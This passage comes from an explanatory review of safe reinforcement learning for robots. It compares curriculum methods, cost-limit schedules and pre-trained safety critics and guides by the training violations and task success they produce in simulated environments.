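| Safety-push | Push a box to a goal | 5 | 3 million | 1 |

In safety-push, the hazards lie in the middle, with a safe corridor on each side and a dead end that can trap the agent.

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods, none of which considers cost:

- CURROT.
- SPDL, a relative of CURROT that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and an average reward condition.
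- PLR, which repeats tasks where the agent's predictions of reward were furthest off.
- GOALGAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty.
- ALP-GMM, which favours tasks on which the agent's results are changing fastest.

The comparison also included three baselines. One trained directly on the target tasks. The other two were simple attempts to make CURROT safer. The "cost-only" version replaced the reward condition with a cost condition, and the "penalty" version subtracted cost from reward. Every method trained its agents with PPO-Lagrangian.

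### Lower regret, among the methods that learned the task

SCG was the only method whose median run had zero final cost and the highest success rate in all three environments. CURROT's final policies also had zero cost in all three, but they succeeded less often outside safety-maze. The other four existing methods did worse.

According to the paper's abstract, SCG had the fewest constraint violations, but when measured by constraint violation regret, the total expected cost above the budget during training, this holds only among methods that also learned the task. In safety-maze, direct training had the lowest regret, and the cost-only and penalty versions of CURROT had about as much regret as SCG or less. However, the success rates of these CURROT versions varied widely between runs, and direct training did not learn the task consistently. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that direct training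 can make an agent too conservative, which would keep its regret low even if it failed at the task.

In safety-maze, CURROT's agents eventually reached every target goal at zero cost, but they had high regret during training. The goals in the hazard therefore made training more harmful without spoiling the final policy. In safety-goal and safety-push, CURROT's curriculum hurt the final policy as well.

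In safety-goal, the penalty and cost-only versions had about as little regret as SCG but learned the task less reliably. Direct training also did better there than in the other environments, because the reward guides the agent throughout each episode. This fits the results from CRAX's Point Goal task, where a hand-made curriculum brought no improvement. In safety-push, direct training had high regret with PPO-Lagrangian and with three other safe algorithms, which suggests that the problem was not specific to PPO-Lagrangian. A fourth environment, safety-passage, gave similar results to safety-goal.

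An agent can also keep its regret low by never reaching the target task, as some of Toonen and Simão's agents did, but that doesn't explain SCG's results. When Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG's final policies on individual target goals with the smallest tolerance, the policies succeeded at zero cost on every goal except some just above the hazards in safety-goal.

The evidence is still narrow. The researchers ran each method only five times. They also set the cost budget to zero, so the results don't show how SCG would handle a task in which some cost is acceptable. Finally, they chose layouts in which reward and safety conflict, so the results show that SCG helps when this conflict exists, but not how common it is.

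### Which parts of SCG matter

To find out which parts of the method were responsible, Koprulu and colleagues removed them one at a time in safety-push:

| Version | Regret in the median run | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCG | Lowest, together with the next version | Zero cost, highest success |
| No high-reward phase | Lowest, together with full SCG | As good, but learned slightly more slowly |
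| No low-cost phase | Slightly higher | Some cost in several runs |
| No annealing | Slightly higher | As good |
| Neither of the first two phases | Highest | Less successful |

The last version still had the cost condition, so that condition alone was not enough. The program also needed an initial search for tasks the agent could perform safely.

SCG was sensitive to its settings too. Lowering c_max from 1 to 0.5 reduced regret in some runs, but results varied more and several final policies incurred cost. Annealing over 5 or 20 rounds instead of 10 lowered the success rate and made regret less predictable. A designer would have to find good settings by trial and error, and on a real robot each trial run would add violations.

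### No guarantee, and a need for safe first tasks

SCG doesn't guarantee any limit on regret. It chooses the agent's task, but once an episode starts, nothing stops the agent from driving into a hazard. According to the workshop paper, this is because PPO-Lagrangian offers no guarantee during training, and because SCG doesn't know how the environment works and, unlike the teacher in CISR, doesn't intervene in an episode. Koprulu and colleagues suggest pairing SCG with a learning algorithm that does guarantee safety.

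The method also depends on its initial tasks. If the initial distribution contains only unsafe tasks, the program may need several rounds to find safe ones, and it learns which tasks are unsafe from the costs the agent incurs on them. A designer therefore still needs to know at least one region where an untrained agent can do little harm.

However, SCG requires fewer physical changes to a real training site than many hand-made curricula. In these experiments it changed only the goal and the tolerance, which an engineer can change in software. Removing the gravel from a floor and putting it back patch by patch would take much more work.

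### Generating tasks at the edge of safety

A program can also look for situations that are *nearly* unsafe, to find and repair the weaknesses of an agent that has already learned its task. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, developed a method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Train an agent with an ordinary learning algorithm.
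2. Record 1,000 episodes and label each one safe or unsafe.
3. Use a neural network to compress each state, here an image of the scene, into a short list of numbers in which similar states lie close together.
4. Fit two boundaries in this compressed space. The inner one encloses states from which the policy is safe by a strict standard, and the outer one applies a more generous standard.
5. Train the agent further from starting states that tend to lead into the zone between the boundaries, which Prashant and Easwaran call "tentatively unsafe".
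6. Record new episodes and estimate the risk again.

If a simulator allows it, an expert can also place the agent directly in a tentatively unsafe state.

The guarantee is a statistical statement about the trained policy. Suppose k of N recorded episodes violate the safety rule, and the boundary has n adjustable numbers. For a chosen error probability δ, the method bounds the policy's probability of a violation by

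ε = (1/N) × [k + n − 1 + √(2(k + n − 1) ln(1/δ))]

With 1,000 episodes, 50 violations, 11 adjustable numbers and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.089. The agent broke the rule in 5% of the recorded episodes, and the method certifies a violation rate of at most 8.9%, with a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The method uses similar reasoning on both boundaries to get a lower and an upper estimate of the risk.

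Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on the four-legged robot Ant and on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. After the first round of training, the estimated risk lay between 11% and 41% for Ant and between 21% and 48% for CartPole. They then compared several ways to continue training for the same number of episodes:

| Further training | Risk estimate, Ant | Risk estimate, CartPole |
|---|---|---|
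| Tentatively unsafe states | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| More ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Genetic curriculum | 14–45% | 6–24% |

The last two are existing curriculum methods meant to make agents more robust. Training on tentatively unsafe states gave the narrowest range and the lowest upper estimate in both tasks. An upper estimate of 15% is still a weak certificate for a machine that works near people, since it allows about one violation in seven episodes.

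SCG is meant to reduce harm during training but doesn't guarantee that it will. Prashant and Easwaran certify a level of risk after training, but their method doesn't limit harm while the agent learns. It begins with 100,000 episodes of ordinary learning and then deliberately sends the agent towards danger, so it should be run in a simulator.

The certificate also depends on three assumptions. Every initial state must be safe, the inner boundary must lie entirely within the outer one, and the recorded episodes must be representative of those the agent will meet in use. The third assumption is the hardest to meet outside a simulator, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. If the gravel on the real floor lies in different places, or people cross the floor more often than they did in the recordings, the 1,000 episodes no longer represent the agent's task and the bound doesn't apply.

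## Should the safety limit itself change during training?

A designer can vary only the cost budget and leave the floor, the gravel and the goal unchanged. The budget can start high and fall to its final value, so that the agent can find the goal before the limit becomes strict. It can also start low and rise, so that the agent is most cautious when it knows least. Both schedules end at the same limit, but the first allows much more harm during training.

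### Why a strict limit can prevent learning

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) gives an example in a grid world called RiverGrid. The agent must cross at least five river cells to reach its goal but may spend at most five steps in the water, so it can succeed only by walking straight ahead. Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian or constrained policy optimisation (CPO) did not find this policy and learned to stay at the starting point. As in HASARD's Remedy Rush, the agents learned about the cost before they learned about the reward.

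*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) calculates how severe this problem can be. Under its rule, which is harsher than a CMDP's, an episode earns nothing if its total cost exceeds the budget. The agent walks down a tree, turning left or right at each fork. Costs rise from the leftmost path to the rightmost, and only the leftmost is within the final budget. With 20 forks, a random agent needs about a million attempts on average to find that path once.

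Suppose the budget instead starts at a level that half of all paths meet. The agent soon learns to turn left at the first fork, and the budget can then tighten until the second turn matters too. By their formula, about 12,000 attempts are enough to learn, with 95% confidence, a policy that turns left at least 90% of the time at every fork. With 12 forks, the formula gives about 4,200 attempts, compared with 4,096 without the loose start, so by this calculation a loose start reduces the number of attempts only in longer tasks.

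The calculation overstates the problem for PPO-Lagrangian, whose agent still collects reward when it is over budget, minus a penalty. RiverGrid shows that such an agent can get stuck anyway.

### Relaxing the limit and restoring it

Shperberg and colleagues call their version of the problem relaxed exploration constrained reinforcement learning, or RECRL. It consists of two CMDPs, one for training and one for deployment, that differ only in their cost limits, with d_train ≥ d_deploy. For a fixed number of training episodes, the agent may use any policy within d_train. The aim is to end up with the policy that solves

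maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d_deploy

Costs during training don't enter this objective, and in a simulator d_train can be infinite.

Their method, the cost-limit curriculum (CLiC), can be added to any algorithm that takes a cost limit. If p is the fraction of training completed, the linear version sets the limit to

d = (1 − p) × d_train + p × d_deploy

A cosine schedule tightens the safety limit more slowly at first than a linear one, and an exponential schedule tightens it faster. Halfway through training, 50% of the extra allowance remains under the linear schedule, 71% under the cosine and 38% under the exponential.

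A dynamic version waits for the agent. It compares the average reward and cost over the latest batch of episodes with the batch before:

1. If either average has changed by more than 10%, the agent is still learning and the limit stays where it is.
2. If both are stable and the agent is within the current limit, the new limit is set just below its recent average cost, but never below d_deploy.
3. If both are stable but the agent is over the limit, the program adds random noise to the policy to make it explore again.

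The main experiments used the Car robot on Level 2 of Safety Gym's Push, Goal and Button tasks. Training took up the first 9.5 million steps, and the deployment limit applied for the last 500,000. Each combination ran five times. The table shows how much more reward the agents earned than agents trained under the deployment limit throughout, as a range over the three tasks:

| Schedule | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO |
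|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

Every schedule helped in every task, including Button, the only one with moving hazards. The largest percentage gains probably reflect a low starting point, since a rise in reward from 1 to 10 is a gain of 900%. With or without a schedule, the PPO-Lagrangian agents met the deployment limit and the CPO agents exceeded it.

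### When the limit tightens

An agent that learned under a loose limit may keep behaving the same way after the limit tightens. On a second RiverGrid map, the agent is allowed to enter only one river cell, but it can walk around the water. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned this detour when they trained under the final limit from the start. With any of the three preset schedules, they learned a policy that broke the limit. The dynamic version found the detour, so it matters whether the schedule responds to the agent.

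Reward can also fall as the limit tightens. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a gradually falling limit. The robot earned a high reward early on but then lost most of its advantage, finishing at 0.86 against 0.85 with a fixed limit, a difference well within the margin of error. Their own method alternates between maximising reward within the current cost budget and minimising cost without giving up that reward. The cost it reaches becomes the next budget. With this method, the robot finished at 0.93. In a simpler task, where a robot drives in circles, the method did worse than the same base algorithm with a fixed limit (27.1 against 31.5) and left almost its whole cost budget unused.

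The benefit of starting with a looser limit seems to depend on how much the final limit obstructs learning. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) started with a limit of 50 and lowered it linearly to 25 over the first 15% of training, partly because an untrained safety critic predicts costs badly and may penalise harmless actions. Without this schedule, the agent earned much less reward on Level 2 of the Goal task. On Level 1, which has fewer obstacles, the drop in reward was mainly early in training. Zhang and Guo ran each version only three times.

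*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also loosens the early limit, but does so to keep the Lagrange multiplier steady. The limit starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the final budget, so the multiplier doesn't jump in response to a large initial gap between cost and limit. The whole method reduced violations by up to 74%, but it also estimates disturbances, so the schedule's share of that reduction is unknown.

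### Where extra violations are acceptable

Shperberg and colleagues compare RECRL to training rescue workers who can survive only three minutes in freezing water. They can practise in warmer water, where fifteen minutes is safe. The looser limit is justified because the same behaviour does less harm in training than in use. The same is true in a simulator, or in a padded laboratory where a collision does little damage.

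On the real floor, a looser limit permits more of the damage the constraint was meant to prevent. The robot's owner might accept this on the gravel if it only drains the battery, but not on the strip where people walk.

If training violations are tolerable in limited numbers, the designer can try to plan for them. For CPO with a linear schedule over B episodes, Shperberg and colleagues prove that

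total training cost ≤ B × (d_train + d_deploy) / 2 + error terms

If the error terms are ignored, a designer who can accept a total cost of 15,000 over 1,000 episodes, with a final limit of 5, could start with a limit of 25. But the error terms are divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies them by 10,000, so the guaranteed bound may be far above the planned total.

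### Starting strict, with the remaining budget in view

Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, instead raises the budget from a low value to the target, because the researchers had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training.

Simmer also adds the remaining budget, z, to what the agent observes. Leaving out discounting, z starts at the budget d and falls by the cost of each step:

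z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − costₜ

Suppose two robots, each with a budget of 5, reach the same point in the middle of a gravel patch by different routes. The one that has already spent 4 must leave by the shortest way, while the one that has spent 1 can continue across. Without z, both robots are in the same state and the policy must treat them alike. Including z also makes a change of budget less abrupt, since an agent that trained with a budget of 10 and now starts with 15 will have 10 left, an amount it has trained with, once it has spent 5.

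Two ways of controlling the schedule were tried. One is a feedback controller that compares the observed cost with a planned budget. It raises the budget when the cost is below the plan and lowers it when the cost is above, in proportion to the current gap and the sum of recent gaps. The other is a small learning program that chooses whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. Its reward is highest for lowering the budget when the agent is well over it, and for raising the budget when the agent is well under it.

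Both controllers ran on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within budget in every episode. After an initial burst of violations, both had far fewer violating episodes than the same algorithm with a constant budget. The feedback controller did better, but it had to be given a planned schedule. When the limit applied only to average cost, showing the agent its remaining budget almost eliminated violations, and neither controller was needed.

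On six Safety Gym tasks, Simmer used a simple schedule that raised the safety limit from 10 to 15, 20 and then 25, with a change every 200 rounds of training. The baseline was the trend-sensitive variant of PPO-Lagrangian with a constant limit of 25. Simmer's average cost over training was between 22% and 30% lower, and the final rewards were mostly similar. For example, in the Goal task with the Point robot, the average cost per 1,000 steps was 17.7 with Simmer and 25.1 with the baseline.

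Most of that reduction follows from the schedule. Four equal stages at 10, 15, 20 and 25 have an average limit of 17.5, so both agents incurred roughly the cost they were allowed. Constraint violation regret, which counts only cost above the final budget, would exclude much of the difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the schedule's effect, because only Simmer's agents could see their remaining budget, and the multiplier's settings differed in three of the six tasks. The researchers acknowledge that Simmer learns more slowly, and that starting with a strict limit makes the first burst smaller but doesn't remove it.

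### The same final limit from both directions

Suppose the final limit is 5 and training has four stages of 100 episodes each. If the agent always incurs exactly the cost it is allowed, the schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Limit in each stage | Total cost | Regret against the final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening | 20, 15, 10, 5 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2,000 | 0 |
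| Loosening | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1,400 | 0 |

Real agents also have a burst of high safety cost early in training. If each of the first 20 episodes has a cost of 25 under every schedule, the regret becomes 3,100 for tightening and 400 for both loosening and a constant limit. Loosening then has less regret than a constant limit only if the strict start makes the burst shorter or smaller.

The multiplier's update rule suggests that this effect may be small. In the earlier worked example, a first-round cost of 25 raised the multiplier from 0 to 2.0 under a limit of 5. Under a limit of 2 it would rise to 2.3, only slightly more. Loosening the limit to 20 would change the early penalty far more, because the multiplier would rise to just 0.5.

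A strict start also requires a task that the agent can complete within the lowest budget, and Simmer assumes that it can. In the first RiverGrid map, the agent can't reach the goal under any limit below five, so it would practise standing still. A strict start is still better for a physical robot whose early mistakes cause damage, if the task allows it. Tightening the limit during training suits a simulator, provided that someone checks the final policy against the final limit. A designer could also combine the two by tightening the limit in simulation and then starting the real robot below its final budget, but none of these studies tests that.

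### A penalty that begins before the limit

A designer can also keep the limit fixed and make the penalty set in gradually. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called IP3O. The penalty grows with the policy's estimated cost and doesn't depend on how long the agent has trained. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the algorithm adds this term to the quantity it minimises:

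- 20 × x, when x is zero or more
- 20 × α × (exp(x/α) − 1), when x is below zero

Below the limit the term is negative, so it acts as a small reward for staying safe. It levels off at −20α, which keeps the agent from gaining ever more reward by avoiding the task. The pressure to reduce cost builds shortly before the agent reaches the limit. With α = 0.5 and a limit of 25, it is about 2% of full strength at a cost of 23, 14% at 24, and 100% at 25. The factor of 20 also applies from the first update, whereas a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero has to build up.

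With IP3O, the designer has to choose α instead of a schedule. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of three groups of simulated tasks. In the third, Safety-Gymnasium, Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.1, and the agents often exceeded the limit but earned more reward. Tests on two running robots showed the same trade-off. An α of 0.1 led to frequent violations, 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward, and higher values brought little further improvement in safety.

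## What can an agent learn about danger before it starts the real task?

A robot can learn in a simulator that driving over gravel is bad, so it doesn't have to find out on the real floor. In *pre-training*, the agent first learns where mistakes are acceptable. It then carries part of what it learned into the target task and continues learning there (*fine-tuning*). It may carry over an estimate of danger, a cautious policy that guides a new one, a practised way of returning to safety, or a whole policy trained under a cost limit. All of these require unsafe experience, which usually comes from a simulator and which the published failure counts leave out.

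### A critic that predicts failure

A designer can rarely list every situation that leads to a fall, but can easily tell when a robot has fallen. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built a method called SQRL on this difference. It needs only a signal that is 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else. From this signal it trains a safety critic, Q_safe(s, a), which estimates the danger of taking action a in state s. The critic learns to match these targets:

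- 1, if s is a failure state
- γ × Q_safe(s′, a′), if it is not

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and γ is the discount factor, 0.7 by default in the experiments. With that default, the value is 0.7 when failure is certain one step ahead, 0.49 when it is two steps ahead, and 0.08 when it is seven steps ahead.

The agent uses the critic to screen its actions. It draws several candidates from its policy, discards those with a value above a threshold ε (0.1 by default), and picks from the rest, favouring those the policy makes likely. If every candidate exceeds ε, it takes the one with the lowest value. In the experiments, these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn more reward in that episode. *Leave no Trace* also screens actions with a threshold, but it needs a second policy to bring the robot back, whereas SQRL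 selects a safer action from the same policy.

With these settings the critic detects danger only about six steps ahead, since a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value below 0.1. That may be enough for a small walking robot, but a heavy vehicle that takes twenty steps to stop would need a larger γ.

### Learning from careful behaviour

The danger of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the robot takes a gentle step towards the gravel. If it then drives at random, it has a 40% chance of entering the gravel on its next move, and the gentle step gets a value of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.20. If it drives carefully, the chance is 2% and the value is about 0.01. A threshold of 0.1 forbids the step in the first case and allows it in the second.

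A critic that learns from all the recorded training data, including the reckless early episodes, will therefore overestimate the risk. Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on recent episodes in which it screened the actions. During pre-training, the agent also favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, which gives the critic the most training data where safe and unsafe actions are hardest to tell apart.

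The implementation departs from this scheme by drawing the next action a′ from the unscreened policy when it computes the targets. An untrained critic predicts that most actions will fail, so screening at that point would reject many safe actions that lead to reward.

### What the safety critic prevented

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. In the second, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. In the third, a robot hand practised rotating a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further without dropping it.

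During fine-tuning with SQRL, the agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time, and the walking robot fell about 5% of the time. A robot trained with the same learning algorithm but no safety critic fell about three times as often, even though it had also pre-trained at the slower speed. The critic therefore prevented falls that pre-training alone did not. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a critic eventually performed better on that task.

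The threshold lets a designer choose how much risk to accept. At 0.05 the agent walked round the lava, and at 0.2 it took the direct route between the pits.

The paper also proves that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε throughout fine-tuning, under four assumptions:

1. The critic is accurate.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
3. The pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later.
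4. Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption rules out small, constant risks. If a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at every step, the critic's value is only about 0.02, well below the threshold, but the robot has a more than 99% chance of falling during a 500-step episode. Srinivasan and colleagues don't rely on these assumptions in their experiments, where the robot did fall.

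Their unsafe experience came from simulation, but they suggest it could also come from a robot that moves slowly, a person standing by to help, or records of past accidents. They recommend choosing ε and γ during pre-training, because testing settings on the target task would itself be unsafe.

### Handing control to a second policy

An estimate of danger can also decide which of two policies acts. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) describes Recovery RL as using offline data to learn where violations happen before the agent starts learning its task. One policy then learns the task while another keeps the agent safe. The offline data must contain violations, so someone or something must already have made those mistakes.

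Entezami and colleagues replace the learned safety policy with a hand-written rule. Their agent pre-trains for 4,000 episodes in a 10-by-10 grid where an obstacle moves up and down. A classifier then learns to recognise the states that led to a collision within two steps. In a new grid, the agent explores freely until the classifier flags such a state. The rule then makes the agent stand still or step out of the obstacle's path.

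In three new 15-by-15 grids, the safety rule reduced the share of training episodes that ended in a collision from 13–29% to 3–6% with one learning algorithm, and from 9–17% to 1–3% with another. The classifier could work in a larger grid because its inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the directions of travel, rather than positions on a particular map. Some of the improvement may come from the rule's ability to choose to stand still, which the ordinary agent could not do.

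Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, blend the two policies instead of switching between them. Their "instinct" network sees the situation and the action that the task policy proposes. It outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1, and the robot executes

m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action)

Training the instinct starts with a policy that has learned to reach goals on an empty floor. This policy is frozen and hazards are added. The robot then drives straight through them, which gives the instinct many collisions to learn from. The instinct gets more reward when m is high and the robot makes progress, and a large penalty when the robot enters a hazard, which encourages it to intervene only when needed.

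Grbic and Risi then combined the frozen instinct with an untrained policy on modified versions of Safety Gym's Button and Push tasks that had only fixed hazards. In the Button task, the median run had 608 violations over 300 rounds of 215 episodes, or about one per hundred episodes. Agents without an instinct had far more violations, even those pre-trained among hazards. The robot with the instinct moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward. All the collisions used to train the instinct happened in the simulator.

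### A guide that doesn't know the goal

The final task is sometimes unknown during pre-training. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy called the safe guide (SaGui) for this situation. It learns in a laboratory or simulator that permits unsafe actions, and it observes costs but has no task. It is rewarded for the distance it moves in each step, with a bonus for varied actions, so it learns to roam widely within the cost limit. A guide trained with only the bonus was also safe, but it covered less ground, and the student policies it guided needed more practice.

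The guide stays within the limit on the target task if the available actions are the same, the limit during pre-training is no higher than the final one, and the guide observes everything that determines future cost. It therefore has to observe the gravel, but it doesn't need the position of the goal.

A new policy, the student, then learns the task with two kinds of help. In the more successful version, the student controls the agent in each episode until it incurs its first cost, and the guide controls the rest of the episode. This works only if the budget allows a small cost, because the guide takes over after the first violation. SQRL instead tries to reject the action that would cause a violation.

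The student also has a reason to imitate the guide. Its reward for action a is

task reward + β × log(probability that the guide would choose a)

The student loses 0.7β for taking an action the guide would choose half the time, and 4.6β for one the guide would choose one time in a hundred. Yang and colleagues set β equal to the Lagrange multiplier on cost, so this penalty grows when the student is over its cost budget and fades once the student is safe.

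The experiments tested SaGui on three Safety Gym floors, with ten runs each. The hardest floor is called "dynamic" because its layout changes before every episode, but its hazards don't move during an episode. Only two methods stayed within the limit throughout training. One was SaGui with the switch at the first cost, and the other relied on an expert that already knew the target task. The student in the second method didn't learn to be safe without that expert. A version of SaGui that gradually reduced the guide's share of control, regardless of cost, exceeded the limit on the two harder floors.

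A safe start and a good result required both kinds of help. When the guide chose all the actions, training was safe, but the student didn't learn a safe, effective policy. The student did end up safe when it chose all the actions itself, but it broke the safety limit early in training.

Yang and colleagues don't count the guide's violations, arguing that these happen in a controlled setting and that one guide can serve many students.

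### A practised way back to safety

Unlike a wheeled robot, a drone cannot stop its motors when the safe action is uncertain, because it would fall. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied two systems with this problem. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole while moving to a chosen position. In the second system, a simulated Skydio X2 drone flies to chosen points. A mistake means tilting too far or leaving the permitted space.

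One approach first trains a safety policy that only returns the system to a stable state. It trains this policy in a simulator that can start the system in any situation, for 2 million steps with a cart and 2.5 million with a drone. It then freezes the safety policy and trains a second policy to reach goals. The second policy starts untrained, so only the safety policy and its critics carry over. The approach relies on physics being the same everywhere, since an agent that can balance in one place can balance in another.

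The critics' estimates determine which policy acts. The safety policy earns 1 for every step in a stable state, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. A predicted total of 100 therefore means the system is already stable, while 74 means it needs about 30 steps to become stable and 49 means about 70. With the cart, the safety policy takes over when the estimate rises above 70 steps and hands back control when it falls below 30. The estimate is an average over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, which makes the switching more cautious. A second group of critics predicts how close the system will come to failure, and the safety policy also takes over if that margin is narrow.

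The baseline was a standard goal-reaching algorithm that ignores safety:

| | CartPole | Skydio X2 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Success rate | About 70%, against 98% for the baseline | Almost the same as the baseline, but less consistent |

The baseline made up to several hundred mistakes per run, while some runs with the safety policy had none. The cart's success rate was lower because some goals lie close to the ends of the track, and the safety policy keeps the cart away from there. Since the baseline wasn't designed to be safe, the comparison doesn't show whether this method is better than SQRL or SaGui.

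### The same cost limit in both stages

The simplest option is to train one policy under a cost limit in a harmless setting, then continue training it under a cost limit in the dangerous one. Knight and Achiam (2020) tried this in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using two simulated robots in a cluttered hallway. The robots saw through a low-resolution depth camera and first learned to get past walls without touching them, so the unsafe experience in pre-training was contact with simulated walls. Knight and Achiam then replaced the walls with poles, or with simulated people whose movements came from a motion-capture database.

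The table compares agents trained from scratch in the new setting with agents that had trained only among walls. The first number is the reward and the second is the cost per episode. The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 over a full 1,000-step episode.

| Robot and obstacles | Trained from scratch | Trained only among walls |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090; 0.4 | 756; 1,000 |
| Point, moving people | 1,040; 16 | 935; 5.5 |
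| Doggo, poles | 800; 1.8 | 877; 3.1 |
| Doggo, moving people | 965; 2.2 | 946; 3.9 |

Three of the four transferred agents were within the limit before any further training. After fine-tuning, the four-legged Doggo matched the reward of agents trained from scratch and had far less total cost in the new setting. The results with people are encouraging but make the agents look slightly safer than they were, because the simulator counted only the first contact with each person. It ignored later contacts because a person can fall on top of the robot.

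The agents also received their latest reward and cost as inputs. They learned to step back after touching something, whereas an agent without these inputs could lean against a wall and keep incurring cost.

### When the real task looks different

The Point robot among poles had a cost of 1,000 in 1,000 steps, so it was touching an obstacle almost the whole time. It had never encountered a round obstacle before, and Knight and Achiam note that a transferred agent can get stuck between the poles. They published fine-tuning curves only for Doggo, so it isn't clear whether the Point robot ever learned to free itself.

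Safety critics can fail in the same way, because a neural network returns a number for any input, even an unfamiliar one. Suppose a robot practises at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within 25 centimetres. The critic correctly learns that it is safe to drive towards gravel half a metre away. At 2 metres per second with the same brakes, the robot needs a full metre to stop. A critic trained only at the lower speeds may still rate the situation as safe. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

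In the CartPole experiments, safety depended strongly on the quality of pre-training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pre-trained four safety policies with the same method and different random seeds. One led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, and the worst led to more than 25. Every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had detected the danger, but too late.

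In a typical failure, the critics disagreed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. The goal-reaching policy takes the cart to places that a policy trained only to balance rarely visits. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as an extra warning signal, or exposing the safety policy to such places during pre-training.

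### When the agent is too cautious

A critic that overestimates danger is harder to correct than one that underestimates it. Underestimates cause accidents, which the agent can learn from, but when the critic blocks a harmless action, the agent never takes it and so never discovers the mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues observed excessive caution in the cube task. On the walking robot, a critic trained on recent episodes was less pessimistic, and the agent earned much more reward during fine-tuning.

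In CartPole, the thresholds for switching to and from the safety policy forced a sharp trade-off between avoiding mistakes and reaching goals. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps and handed back control at 30, no run had a mistake, but the cart reached few of its goals. With both thresholds at 70, it reached more goals but made so many mistakes that the protection was nearly useless. Separate thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best compromise. For the drone, however, equal thresholds were safest. A designer therefore can't copy the settings from one machine to another and has to find them before the real task begins.

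### When safe habits disappear

Fine-tuning changes the network to earn more reward on the new task, which can overwrite the safe behaviour. A cost limit doesn't fully prevent this, because the multiplier adjusts only after costs have occurred. Grbic and Risi warn that an agent may forget how to avoid hazards when it retrains.

Results differ on how well safety from pre-training carries over to the real task. In Knight and Achiam's hallway, a pre-trained policy kept most of its safe behaviour. Grbic and Risi's pre-trained agents had fewer collisions than untrained ones, but still had large spikes in collisions in the Push task. Yang and colleagues pre-trained two standard safe algorithms and found no safety benefit, and sometimes harm.

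One possible explanation is how much the reward changed. In the hallway it stayed the same, and only the obstacles were new. Grbic and Risi's agents went from reaching goals to pressing buttons or pushing a box. In the SaGui experiments, the reward changed from moving as far as possible to reaching a goal, and Yang and colleagues blame the new reward. The studies also used different robots and algorithms, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a plain warm start gives less protection the more the new task differs from the old one.

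The more reliable methods store the safety knowledge where task training can't overwrite it. The instinct network and the CartPole safety policy stay frozen, and SQRL's published fine-tuning procedure updates the policy but not the safety critic. SaGui lets the student's whole network change but keeps a frozen guide to pull the student back.

### When old knowledge slows new learning

Freezing a pre-trained critic preserves what it has learned, including its errors. Further training on the target task could correct those errors, but one robot experiment suggests that this can go wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot-arm movements. At each decision, the model generated 32 short movement sequences, and the robot executed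 the one that a critic rated highest. This critic estimated progress on the task, not safety.

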